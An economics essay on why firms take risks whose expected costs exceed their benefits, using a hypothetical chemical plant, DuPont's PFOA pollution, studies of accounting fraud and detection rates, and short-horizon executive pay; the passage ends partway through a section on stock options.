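# Why firms take risks whose expected costs exceed their benefits

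## Counting costs: society, the firm and the people who decide

Firms sometimes break the law, or run a serious risk of an accident, even though the expected harm is larger than anything they stand to gain. A factory lets waste into a river when a filter would have cost little. A mine stays open with bad ventilation. A company publishes accounts that its own finance staff know to be false. Economists have mostly explained such conduct by incentives, and sociologists by what people inside an organisation come to regard as normal. The question of why firms take such risks also applies to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

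The puzzle appears only in a total-cost analysis, which counts all the expected costs and benefits of a decision, regardless of who they fall on or when. The people who make the decision seldom have a reason to count them all. They count only some, and among those the benefits can exceed the costs.

### One decision, three accounts

Suppose the executive in charge of a chemical plant can skip a $10 million safety upgrade. Without the upgrade, there is a 10% chance of an explosion that the upgrade would prevent. An explosion would do $300 million of harm to the people who live nearby. It would cost the firm $80 million in damages and $30 million in business lost to rivals, or $110 million in total. The executive earns a $1 million bonus if she keeps to her budget, and she plans to leave in three years. There is a 3% chance that the explosion happens before she leaves, which would cost her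 $5 million in pay. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so in this made-up example the expected cost of skipping the upgrade is different for society, the firm and the executive.

| Whose account | Gain from skipping | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $10m | 10% of $300m = $30m | −$20m |
| Long-term shareholders | $10m less the $1m bonus = $9m | 10% of $110m = $11m | −$2m |
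| The executive | $1m | 3% of $5m = $0.15m | +$0.85m |

If investigators instead trace the explosion to the missing upgrade only half the time, and the firm otherwise pays nothing, the shareholders' expected cost drops to $5.5 million and their total becomes a gain of $3.5 million. Society's total stays at minus $20 million, because damages only move money from the shareholders to the neighbours.

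The $10 million saving counts as a benefit to society because the plant's owners are members of society too. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), the article that revived the economic study of lawbreaking, applies the same principle by measuring the net damage from offences as the harm minus the offender's gain. If the upgrade had cost $40 million, skipping it would have been the right decision by this measure.

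Social cost is the cost to everyone affected, including people outside the firm. Private cost is the part that falls on the firm and its owners. The gap can be wide even in ordinary workplaces. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, estimates in *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025) that injuries and new cases of work-related illness cost £22.9 billion in 2023/24. Employers bore £4.3 billion of that, about 19%, so an employer who considers only his own costs leaves out most of the total. Workers bore £13.4 billion, nearly all of it the estimated value of lost life and health, and taxpayers bore £5.2 billion. These totals combine careful and careless employers, and they exclude both the cost of precautions and the cancers that appear decades later, so they don't show whether any given employer spends too little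 on safety.

"The firm's account" is shorthand for the account of its owners. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) warns against treating a company as a person with motives, because it is a legal fiction through which many people contract with one another. Owners also differ in what they want. James Park's *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Securities Fraud* points out that some shareholders want the highest possible price in the near term so that they can sell. A shareholder who sells before the explosion, to a buyer who knows nothing of the missing upgrade, keeps his share of the saving and leaves the buyer with the risk. The table therefore uses long-term shareholders.

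The costs and benefits to the executive govern what happens at the plant. Government agencies often tell employers that safety pays. Hopkins (1999), in *For whom does safety pay?*, drew on a mine disaster in Australia and on studies of the Zeebrugge ferry, the Bhopal gas leak and the Piper Alpha oil platform. He argued that the slogan may be true in the abstract but is irrelevant unless safety pays for the people who make the decisions, and he found that too often it does not.

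An agency problem arises when someone decides on behalf of others whose gains and losses differ from his own. The plant has one because skipping the upgrade earns the executive $0.85 million and costs the shareholders $2 million.

Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the firm does. If everything the firm owned were worth $50 million, an explosion would cost the shareholders at most that much. The firm would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, for the rest of the damages.

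Shareholders may tolerate an executive who loses them money because preventing the loss would cost them more. Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of an agency relationship into what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" that remains after both. If an independent engineer charged $3 million to check the plant, the shareholders would do better to accept the $2 million loss. By similar reasoning, Jensen and Meckling held that a manager can fail to maximise the firm's value without any inefficiency. But this comparison covers only owners and managers and leaves out the neighbours' losses, so sensible owners may refuse to spend $3 million on a check that would save society $20 million.

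Agency problems do not always lead managers to take more risk. Park notes that early agency theory predicted that managers would sacrifice profit for leisure, and critics in the 1970s thought executives were too cautious. Whether an executive leans towards risk or caution depends on how risk affects her pay and prospects.

### The deterrence condition

Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money, p the probability of conviction and U the value the person puts on a sum, the expected value of offending is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payoff, this reduces to Y − pf, which is positive whenever Y is larger than pf.

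Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, adapted the idea to companies by splitting the punishment in two. A firm that maximises value for its shareholders offends when

B > p(L + R)

where B is the benefit, p the chance that the authorities or the public catch the firm, L the legal penalty and R the reputational penalty. The reputational penalty is the value a firm loses after exposure because customers, lenders and investors deal with it on worse terms, apart from fines and damages. Shapira and Zingales justify risk neutrality by the position of shareholders who spread their money over many companies. It suits an executive less well, because her job and much of her wealth may sit in one firm.

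For the chemical plant, B is $9 million, L is $80 million and R is $30 million. The probability p is the chance of an explosion multiplied by the chance that investigators trace it. If they trace every explosion, the right-hand side is $11 million and a value-maximising firm installs the upgrade. The firm breaks even when they trace about 82% of explosions.

Courts and regulators also weaken deterrence when they acquit the guilty or convict the innocent. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for offending, while wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for behaving well. A firm's incentive to take care depends only on the difference between the two. If courts acquit 20% of guilty defendants and convict 10% of innocent ones, that difference is 70% of the nominal penalty.

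Delay also shrinks the right-hand side. A penalty due in T years is worth (L + R)/(1 + r)^T today, where r is the yearly return the firm can earn on the money. Suppose that lawsuits over an explosion take ten years and r is 7%. The $110 million is then worth $56 million today, the expected cost falls from $11 million to $5.6 million, and skipping the upgrade gains the shareholders $3.4 million even if the firm is always caught. The ten-year delay reduces the expected cost about as much as a 50% chance of escaping the penalty would. The effect is far larger over several decades. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the more than $1 billion in sanctions that the chemical company DuPont paid between 1997 and 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984, when its managers decided to go on polluting. A total-cost analysis also discounts late harms, so the accounts differ mainly because of the time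 between the harm and the penalty.

Putting these pieces together gives the expected sanction: the probability of being caught multiplied by everything the firm would then lose, discounted for delay.

In principle the law can make a firm's expected costs match society's. If the authorities catch a fraction p of offenders and each does harm h, a fine of h/p makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If the authorities traced half of all explosions, the plant's fine would have to be $600 million. Even an ideal enforcer would usually stop somewhat short of full deterrence, because the last offenders it would deter gain almost as much as the harm they do. Leaving them undeterred does society little net harm and saves money on inspectors. Many legal systems also hold a firm liable only if it was at fault. A firm that meets the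 required standard then pays nothing for the harm that remains, so that harm isn't included in the price of its product.

### Expected cost and realised cost

Neither an explosion nor a decade without one proves whether skipping an upgrade was a good bet. If ten plants all skip the $10 million upgrade, one explodes on average. Journalists and prosecutors go through that plant's files, while the executives at the other nine can point to money saved and a clean record. But all ten took the same bad bet, because together they saved $100 million and caused an average of $300 million of harm. If the upgrade had cost $40 million per plant, skipping it would have been a good bet, even though one plant in the ten would still have exploded on average.

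Detailed records of corporate risk-taking come mostly from disasters. A study based on them will miss equally reckless decisions that ended well, and may classify some reasonable decisions as reckless. Researchers can address this by examining what people knew when they made their decisions. Shapira and Zingales use internal company documents to do this because, they argue, deterrence depends on the penalty and risk of detection that managers perceived at the time. They could not observe what penalty the managers expected, so they assumed that the managers had foreseen the actual one, which makes it harder to show that polluting was profitable.

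The law must also choose between penalizing a risk and penalizing the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with punishing it when the tank bursts. If a plant without the upgrade has a 10% chance of exploding, a firm faces the same expected fine whether every such plant is fined $30 million or only those that explode are fined $300 million. The smaller fine is easier to collect from a firm with limited assets, but someone must estimate the danger in advance.

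### What an explanation has to show

A decision-maker will never take a risk whose expected costs exceed its benefits if he bears all the costs, keeps all the benefits, estimates both correctly, cares about the net result, and can decline without loss to himself. An explanation of why a firm took such a risk therefore has to show that at least one of these conditions did not hold. Saying that the firm was greedy or that it saved money does not show this.

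The costs of these risks often fall on someone other than the people who decide to take them. Park distinguishes two cases that people tend to confuse. In one, managers enrich themselves or protect their jobs at the company's expense. In the other, they raise the company's profits at the expense of everyone else. He finds that the motives are mixed in practice, and more so now that companies pay managers in shares. He also observes that executives on plain salaries polluted, paid bribes and cut spending on safety, which counts against blaming pay alone.

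The decision-makers may instead have underestimated the cost. An executive who sincerely puts the chance of an explosion at 1% will calculate an expected harm of $3 million and conclude that skipping the upgrade saves society $7 million. She can make this mistake without being selfish. But this explanation requires evidence of what she believed and why, because ignorance can be convenient. A proper study costs money and leaves a document that a court may later demand.

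The firm may also have taken the risk because holding back alone would have cost it more. Suppose that a rival has skipped its own upgrade and cut its prices. If the firm upgraded by itself, it would lose $5 million in profit on top of the cost of the work. Skipping costs the shareholders $2 million and upgrading now costs them $5 million, so they skip, although both firms would have been $2 million better off if both had upgraded. Anyone offering this explanation has to show that the loss was real, because a firm that faced no such loss would also say "our competitors would have done it anyway."

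These mechanisms can act together, and none has to be extreme. If investigators trace half of all explosions and the lawsuits take ten years, the plant's expected sanction falls from $11 million to $2.8 million, because the two reductions multiply. That drop does not matter to an executive who also underestimates the danger. Fixing one problem may therefore leave the firm's decision unchanged. If penalties were certain and immediate, the expected sanction would return to $11 million, but the firm with the price-cutting rival would still gain $3 million by skipping the upgrade.

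## When misconduct pays the firm and when it does not

DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia is one of the few cases where outsiders can do the deterrence calculation with a company's own numbers. Between 1951 and 2013 the plant made Teflon using PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. The plant released PFOA through its chimneys, piped it into the Ohio River, and trucked waste containing it to landfills. When neighbours sued, their lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to work out what the company stood to gain and lose.

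### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont's scientists had known since the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the company monitored seven pregnant workers who had handled the chemical, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA.

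The heads of nine business units met at headquarters that May. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it and change nothing. They chose the third option, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what each option was worth in 1984. DuPont's managers had estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of profit at risk each year. The profits up to 2013 come to roughly $1.1 billion when discounted at about 17%, a rate that includes a premium for business risk. According to the memo on the meeting, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value those costs at $18.8 million.

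Their estimate of the harm is deliberately low. They counted only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and only the six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to the chemical. Where the panel gave a range, they used the lowest figure. They also left out environmental damage and illness after 2013. Even so, they estimated 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. Medical costs, plus $3.6 million for each life lost, bring the estimated harm to $369 million.

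| Option in 1984 | Society | Shareholders, if the chance of paying the penalty is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | 0 | 0 |
| Use it with an incinerator | $1,100m − $19m = $1,081m | $1,081m |
| Use it without an incinerator | $1,100m − $369m = $731m | $1,100m − 10% of $100m = $1,090m |

The $100 million in the last row is the 1984 value of the penalties DuPont eventually paid. The table assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm and all the liability, which overstates the case for building it. At a cost of $18.8 million, it was worth building from society's point of view even if it prevented only about 5% of the harm. Giving up PFOA altogether was never in the shareholders' interest. The profits were eleven times the penalty, so DuPont would have gained by continuing even if it had been certain to pay.

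### The 19% threshold

Skipping the incinerator saved $18.8 million and exposed the company to a penalty of about $100 million. With p as the chance of being caught, skipping paid as long as

p × $100 million < $18.8 million

which means any p below about 19%. Shapira and Zingales set the reputational penalty at zero for this calculation. If DuPont had also expected to lose business worth $100 million in 1984 money, the threshold would have been about 9%.

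The penalty looks small because DuPont paid it so late. It paid a $200,000 fine in 1997. In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, agreed to fund about $350 million of medical research and monitoring, and paid the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it settled 3,500 lawsuits for $670 million. These payments total about $1.14 billion. Shapira and Zingales discounted them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. Applying that rate to each payment gives $97 million, two-thirds of it from the 2005 payments. The 2017 settlement was larger, but twelve more years of discounting cut its present value by another two-thirds.

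Shapira and Zingales also say, more loosely, that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of 7.2%. At 9.8%, a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 was worth only $46 million in 1984, and the threshold chance of being caught would have been 41%. If DuPont had paid the whole $1.14 billion in 1989, five years after the meeting, the penalty would have been worth about $717 million in 1984, and a 3% chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator.

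The right interest rate is less obvious. The yield on ten-year government debt, which was 13.5% in May 1984, may be the better guide for a penalty decades away. A higher rate lowers the present value of the distant penalty, but it also lowers the present value of the yearly cost of running an incinerator.

| Yearly discount rate | 1984 value of the penalties | Threshold with abatement fixed at $18.8m | Threshold with abatement costs discounted to match |
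|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $186m | 10% | 20% |
| 9.8% | $97m | 19% | 19% |
| 13.5% | $43m | 43% | 27% |

To make the two sides comparable, the last column subtracts 4.2% for expected inflation from each rate, since the running costs would have risen with prices. The threshold then moves much less, from 19% to 27%.

Two other changes to the calculation would each lower the threshold to about 16%. The first is to the cost of the incinerator. The $18.8 million is roughly what it would have cost if it ran for ever, but it would have cost about $15 million if it had closed in 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA. The second is to the count of penalties, which stops in 2017. Adding a further $1 billion paid in 2025 would have little effect because it would have been worth only $22 million in 1984.

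### What the executives expected and believed

Nobody knows how likely the executives thought they were to be caught, but Shapira and Zingales argue that their estimate can hardly have been above 19%. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies a partial amnesty for reporting risks late. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so they had evidently not reported most of the risks they knew about.

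Shapira and Zingales also point to four strokes of bad luck for DuPont:

- A farming family found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
- DuPont's own lawyer wrote frank emails about PFOA without realising that the other side could one day read them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
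- The neighbours' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of some 65,000 people, which supplied the proof for the much larger settlement of 2017.

If each of these had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen together about 6% of the time.

There are good reasons not to rely on that 6%. Almost any event looks improbable once you list the particular steps that led to it. The chance of being caught is the total across every possible route, including those that never happened. An employee of 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, reported concerns to the regulator, and 3M's later announcement that it would phase out the chemical alerted the neighbours' lawyer. Some of the four events also increased the size of the penalty, which is separate from its likelihood. The amnesty and the decade or more that passed before anyone sued are better evidence than the 6%.

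A more basic objection is that the executives may never have weighed profits against penalties at all. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and if the executives believed this, they expected little harm and little liability. Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt anyone. They reply that the memo left out important findings and gave no assurance that the neighbours' exposure was safe, although DuPont had set very strict limits for its own workers. The executives also knew that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping.

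As evidence that managers feared a large penalty, Shapira and Zingales cite insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". They date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought in May 1984. The company's later conduct is stronger evidence. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued", and they would have had less reason to delay if they had been confident that PFOA was harmless.

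The 19% threshold shows that polluting could have paid, but not whether the executives chose it for that reason. Shapira and Zingales wrote in a summary of an earlier version that even a manager who cared only about shareholder value would have polluted. An agency problem therefore isn't needed to explain the decision, and a board that perfectly served its long-term shareholders would have had no financial reason to overrule it.

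### Why courts, regulators and customers did not stop it

Victims can't sue over a chemical they don't know exists, and about 85,000 chemicals are on the market. The Tennants, the farming family who brought the first lawsuit, suspected the plant only because their cattle died after drinking from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. If DuPont had buried less waste there or lined the landfill, the family might never have noticed.

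DuPont also lengthened the delay itself. One of its lawyers held workshops for employees on what not to write down. Executives received numbered copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects and had to return them for shredding. Companies can also offer victims who find out a larger settlement in return for secrecy. Lawyers who finance their own cases usually accept, since a long fight over an unstudied chemical may ruin them. The Tennants' lawyer, Robert Bilott, had a salary from a large firm and kept going for almost twenty years.

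Regulators depended on the same hidden information. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let companies keep using existing chemicals, including PFOA, unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. The companies held most of that evidence, and the EPA relied on them to report it. A company could always tell itself that it had found some risk but not a substantial one. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. When DuPont measured exposure far above its own limit of 1 part per billion, it adopted a new limit of 150 parts per billion.

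West Virginia officials also had another reason not to press DuPont hard, since it might be the only nearby employer for a chemist who left the state agency. The official who signed the state's first agreement with the company later joined the consultancy that DuPont had hired to carry it out. Shapira and Zingales caution that such a move isn't proof of a bargain, because some research finds that the hope of a job in industry makes enforcement staff work harder.

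Misconduct loses a firm business only if somebody finds out about it and spreads the news, other people believe it, and enough customers or investors act on it. Each step was difficult around DuPont's plant. Local newspapers depended partly on DuPont's advertising and attacked the people who sued. Neighbours walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. The national press took an interest in the early 2000s and again in the mid-2010s, both times after the lawsuits had produced documents it could safely quote. By then most of the 1984 board had died or retired. Shortly before DuPont lost the first trial over the illnesses, it moved the business into a separate company, Chemours, and afterwards referred journalists' questions to that company.

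Lawsuits, regulation and reputation can make up for one another's failures only if they miss different offences. Suppose each misses half of all offences. Only one in eight escapes all three if they miss them independently, but half escape if all three depend on the same documents and the company keeps those secret. PFOA was close to this last case for decades.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it looked like an unlikely offender. It was respected, proud of its safety research, and rich enough to afford the incinerator easily. Its history is therefore good evidence that pollution can pay a reputable firm, but a single case can't show how often pollution pays or whether other kinds of misconduct do.

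### What exposure costs a firm that lied to investors

For accounting fraud, the best-known estimates suggest the opposite. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied the 585 firms that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up how far each firm's shares fell, compared with the market, on the days when news of the misconduct came out. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first sign of trouble, which was often the firm's own admission of irregularities or the departure of its auditor.

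Part of any such fall only corrects an inflated share price. Suppose a firm has $100 of assets on its books, and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150. Its managers invent another $10 of assets, and its market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, its market value should fall by $15 even if nobody punishes the firm. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction by multiplying each firm's largest write-off during the affair by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. They subtracted the correction, fines and settlements from the total loss in market value, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. The 384 firms with enough data lost a total of $152.5 billion.

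| Part of the loss | Amount | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4bn | $1.00 |
| Fines | $5.0bn | $0.13 |
| Settlements with shareholders | $8.6bn | $0.23 |
| Reputational penalty | $101.5bn | $2.71 |

For each dollar of inflation, the firm lost that dollar and another $3.08 (the table's entries add up to a cent less because of rounding). The reputational penalty was about 7.5 times the legal one. In the example, the firm's value would fall from $165 by $15 and then by another $46, to $104. It would have been worth $150 if its managers had told the truth.

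Because the reputational penalty is a remainder, it includes any loss the other categories missed. If investors learn from the scandal that the business has worse prospects than they thought, beyond what the write-off shows, that loss is counted as reputational. So is the cost of new controls and of the time managers spend with investigators. Other errors make the penalty look too small. Many write-offs have nothing to do with fraud, and including them makes the correction too large. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange, and their later losses do not appear in the data. Among the 194 that survived, the reputational penalty was higher, at $3.83 per dollar.

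A few giant firms also account for most of the totals. The average firm lost $397 million, but the median firm lost $21 million. For the median firm, legal penalties were zero, so reputation accounted for an even larger share of the loss. The exact multiple is uncertain, but legal penalties are less than a tenth of the total, and I see no plausible correction that would make them the main cost.

### How many frauds come to light

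Karpoff's firms had all been caught. Estimating a firm's expected cost of fraud also requires knowing what share of frauds are detected, and hidden frauds are hard to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that share using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients fell under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who did not want to take on clients with hidden fraud, while journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar cases. Frauds that had begun before anyone foresaw these events came under much closer scrutiny.

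Suppose fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other firms, at a rate F, and the search exposed every fraud at the former clients. The rate of exposed fraud is then F among the former clients and d × F at other firms, where d is the share of frauds exposed in normal times. Dividing the second rate by the first gives d. If, for example, fraud was exposed at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other firms, d would be a third.

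Dyck and colleagues estimated d at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They found, using eight measures of proven or suspected misconduct, that Andersen's clients had not been unusually dishonest before the collapse. Earlier researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, so Dyck and colleagues also compared Andersen's Texan clients with similar firms and found no difference.

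The search is much less likely to have exposed every fraud, because about a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If the search missed some frauds, d is too high. If it found only 80% of them, the true share would be about 26% rather than a third. Auditors probably also looked harder at everyone else after Enron, which pushes the estimate up. A third is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a midpoint. The cases are also alleged frauds, since companies nearly always settle before a court rules on intent.

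### The expected loss per dollar

Multiplying the two results gives a rough expected cost. If a third of frauds are detected and exposure costs an extra $3.08 per inflated dollar, the expected extra loss is about $1.03, with a range of $0.74 to $1.39 across the confidence interval. Karpoff's sample consists of government enforcement actions, and when Dyck and colleagues measured fraud by one type of enforcement notice, they estimated a detection rate of 52%, which would raise the expected extra loss to $1.60.

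This sum rests on several assumptions:

- The frauds that stay hidden would have cost as much, per dollar, as the ones that came out. If investigators mostly find the worst cases, $1.03 is too high.
- A hidden fraud costs the firm nothing. Dyck and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into cover-ups, instead put its cost at 11% of the value of the firm's shares, which would make $1.03 too low.
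- Exposure comes at once. If it comes after three years and the firm discounts at 10%, the $1.03 shrinks to $0.77.
- Averages from two different groups of firms belong together. Dyck and colleagues studied only companies with more than $750 million in assets, while Karpoff's sample included very small ones.

Long-term shareholders also profit from an inflated share price only if the firm sells overpriced shares to somebody else. If the firm issues new shares equal to 10% of its value, the buyers overpay by about ten cents for each dollar of inflation. The existing shareholders gain those ten cents but face an expected loss of $1.03. Fraud would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%. Even a firm that could turn the whole dollar into cash would need a chance below 32%, so it would only about break even.

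### Whom reputational penalties protect

DuPont faced a threshold of 19% with no reputational penalty. If its customers and investors had imposed a reputational penalty 7.5 times as large as the legal one, as happened to the firms with false accounts, DuPont would have risked about $850 million in 1984 money. That would have lowered the threshold to about 2% and made the incinerator look cheap by comparison.

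That did not happen, and research on other firms suggests that it seldom does. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly applied a similar method to environmental violations in 2005, and Karpoff surveyed the literature in 2014. Shapira and Zingales summarise that survey as finding that firms suffer no significant reputational loss when they harm third parties, unlike when they harm people who have contracts with them.

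The likely reason is that lenders, customers and investors offer a firm worse terms when they fear its misconduct will hurt them. A lender who learns that last year's accounts were false has grounds to doubt this year's, and charges more. But a company that buys Teflon learns nothing about its next delivery when PFOA is found in somebody's well. Shareholders may even welcome pollution if it raises profits. Consistent with this explanation, Karpoff and colleagues found that reputational losses were larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, the promises that customers and suppliers have to take on trust.

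The division has exceptions. Some customers do boycott polluters, and customers may infer from an accident that kills bystanders that the firm is careless with their safety too. How long the penalty takes also matters. Cases in Karpoff's sample took a little over four years on average from the first news to the last ruling, whereas DuPont paid its largest settlement 33 years after the meeting. A firm whose pollution made people ill within a week would have far less time to profit from it.

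### When the owners lose too

The owners' interests alone can explain misconduct when the victims have no dealings with the firm and the harm is slow and hard to trace. What the executives believed may still matter, as it does for DuPont, but the explanation does not require that they cheated their shareholders.

Misconduct against customers, lenders or investors is harder to explain this way, especially when it is likely to come out soon. A carmaker that hides faulty brakes injures the people whose business it needs. Yet Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in an average year. Some may have had good reason to think they would escape detection, or may have been about to sell many shares. This is unlikely to have been true of most, since fraud pays the owners only when the chance of exposure is very small.

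For the rest, either the decision-makers misjudged the odds or they stood to gain something that the owners did not. Dyck and colleagues start from the second possibility, that managers who own few shares may break the law to enrich themselves even when it costs the company more than it brings in. As a shareholder, a manager who owns 1% of the shares bears about one cent of the $1.03.

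## Executive pay and short time horizons

A manager who owns shares bears part of a fraud's cost only if she still holds them when the fraud comes out.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a firm worth $2 billion. She falsifies the accounts, and the firm's market value rises to $2.4 billion. She then sells her shares for $24 million instead of the $20 million they were really worth, and gains $4 million at the buyers' expense. If a third of frauds come to light and exposure costs the firm an extra $3.08 per dollar of inflation, the firm's expected extra loss is

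1/3 × 3.08 × $400 million ≈ $411 million

That is about a hundred times her gain, and she bears none of it. Only a personal penalty, such as a fine, a lost career or a prison sentence, can deter her. Since she has a one-in-three chance of facing it, the penalty has to be as bad for her as losing more than $12 million.

If she had kept all her shares, she would have gained nothing once the price returned to its true level, and her expected loss would have been 1% of $411 million, or $4.1 million. If she had sold a fraction s of them, her expected gain in millions of dollars would have been 4s − 4.1(1 − s), which is positive when s is more than just over half. Stock-based pay (shares or options) aligns her interests with those of the other owners only while she has to hold it.

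Some executives sell shares at opportune times. Kedia and Philippon describe managers who exercise options and sell shares while their firms misreport. Such sales also happen when nobody has broken the law. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) reports that chief executives sell their own shares soon after using company money to buy back the firm's shares, which is hard to reconcile with the usual justification that the shares were cheap.

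### Why compliance is easy to neglect

An executive can also push costs into the future by spending too little on the firm's compliance programme, which is the set of rules, training, checks and reporting channels meant to stop employees breaking the law. Staff and training cost money, but the larger cost may be the profit the firm gives up by hiring more carefully and setting lower sales targets. The firm pays these costs now, while the benefit, a smaller penalty, may be many years away.

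Armour, Gordon and Min (2018), in *Short-Changing Compliance*, consider a firm with a 5% chance of being investigated each year. Its chief executive sells her shares after six years, roughly the average tenure for a chief executive. The chance of an investigation while she owns them is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, compared with 64% over twenty years.

To put money on this, suppose that the first investigation would cost the firm $100 million, and that a compliance programme costing $15 million today would halve the penalty. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected saving up to year n, in millions of dollars, is

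25 × [1 − (0.95/1.05)ⁿ]

The programme saves $25 million over the life of the firm, so long-term shareholders gain $10 million from it. It saves only $11 million in the first six years, which leaves a loss of about $4 million for anyone who considers only those years. Armour and colleagues add that these figures understate the value of compliance to shareholders. A firm cannot insure against most penalties for misconduct or predict when it will have to pay them, so a large penalty may force it to sell assets quickly or borrow on bad terms.

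The six-year horizon does harm only because investors can't see the compliance programme. If they could, whoever bought her shares in year six would pay for the savings still to come, just as investors pay today for the distant profits of a new factory. Firms publish almost nothing about compliance, and what outsiders do learn is unreliable. In a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 20% of companies reported that their board had a compliance committee. Armour and colleagues checked data on public companies for the same year and found that 3.4% had a separate compliance committee, or 5.1% counting every committee with "compliance" in its name.

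Armour and colleagues use a model with two kinds of firm to explain why many firms would rather not advertise their compliance programmes. One firm in ten has a high risk of misconduct because it pays aggressive bonuses and hires carelessly. It has a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty, while the other firms have a 10% chance. An effective programme halves the penalty and costs a high-risk firm $600,000 but a low-risk firm only $200,000. Both kinds of firm would be worth more with one. But a high-risk firm that explains why it spent $600,000 reveals to investors that it is high-risk. If it spends $200,000 like the other firms, it gets no reduction in the penalty, but investors can't tell it apart from them.

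| High-risk firm's choice | Spending | Expected penalty | True cost | Cost that investors allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective programme, disclosed | $0.6m | $2.5m | $3.1m | $3.1m |
| Token programme | $0.2m | $5.0m | $5.2m | $1.15m |

Investors who expect high-risk firms to hide their risk allow for the average cost across all firms. That average is $1.15 million, since 10% of firms bear a cost of $5.2 million and the other 90%, which are low-risk, bear $0.7 million. The token programme makes the firm $2.1 million worse off but keeps its market value $1.95 million higher until the investigation. An executive who will sell their shares before then prefers the token programme.

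The model assumes that investors have no other way to recognise a high-risk firm, which is less plausible once the firm has a record of fines or a reputation for bonuses that reward ruthlessness. Directors are supposed to correct an executive's short horizon, but American public companies now pay their directors mostly in stock too. Delaware courts, which decide many of the cases against directors, hold them liable for poor oversight only when it amounts to bad faith.

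*Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor 2016) cites prosecutors' estimate that BP saved $9.6 million through lax maintenance of its pipes before the oil spill at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. BP paid a $20 million fine, but its total costs were at least $605 million, including about $500 million for construction. If the fine had been the only cost, neglecting the pipes would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of a spill was below 48%. With all the costs counted, the chance had to be below 1.6%. Leaving out construction raises that threshold to 9%, and the true figure lies between the two because BP would have had to replace some of the worn pipe anyway. BP's chief executive had given some 250 senior managers annual contracts based on their divisions' short-term profits. These contracts rewarded managers for savings in the year they made them, although one case can't show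 that the contracts caused the neglect.

### Options reward volatility

A share gains and loses value with the company. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the share price ends below that fixed price, the holder lets the option lapse and loses nothing more.

Suppose the share price is $100. A careful plan is certain to raise it to $105, and a gamble is equally likely to take it to $140 or $60.

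| What the executive holds | Value under the careful plan | Average value under the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One share | $105 | $100 |
| An option to buy at $100 | $5 | $20 |
| An option to buy at $20 | $85 | $80 |

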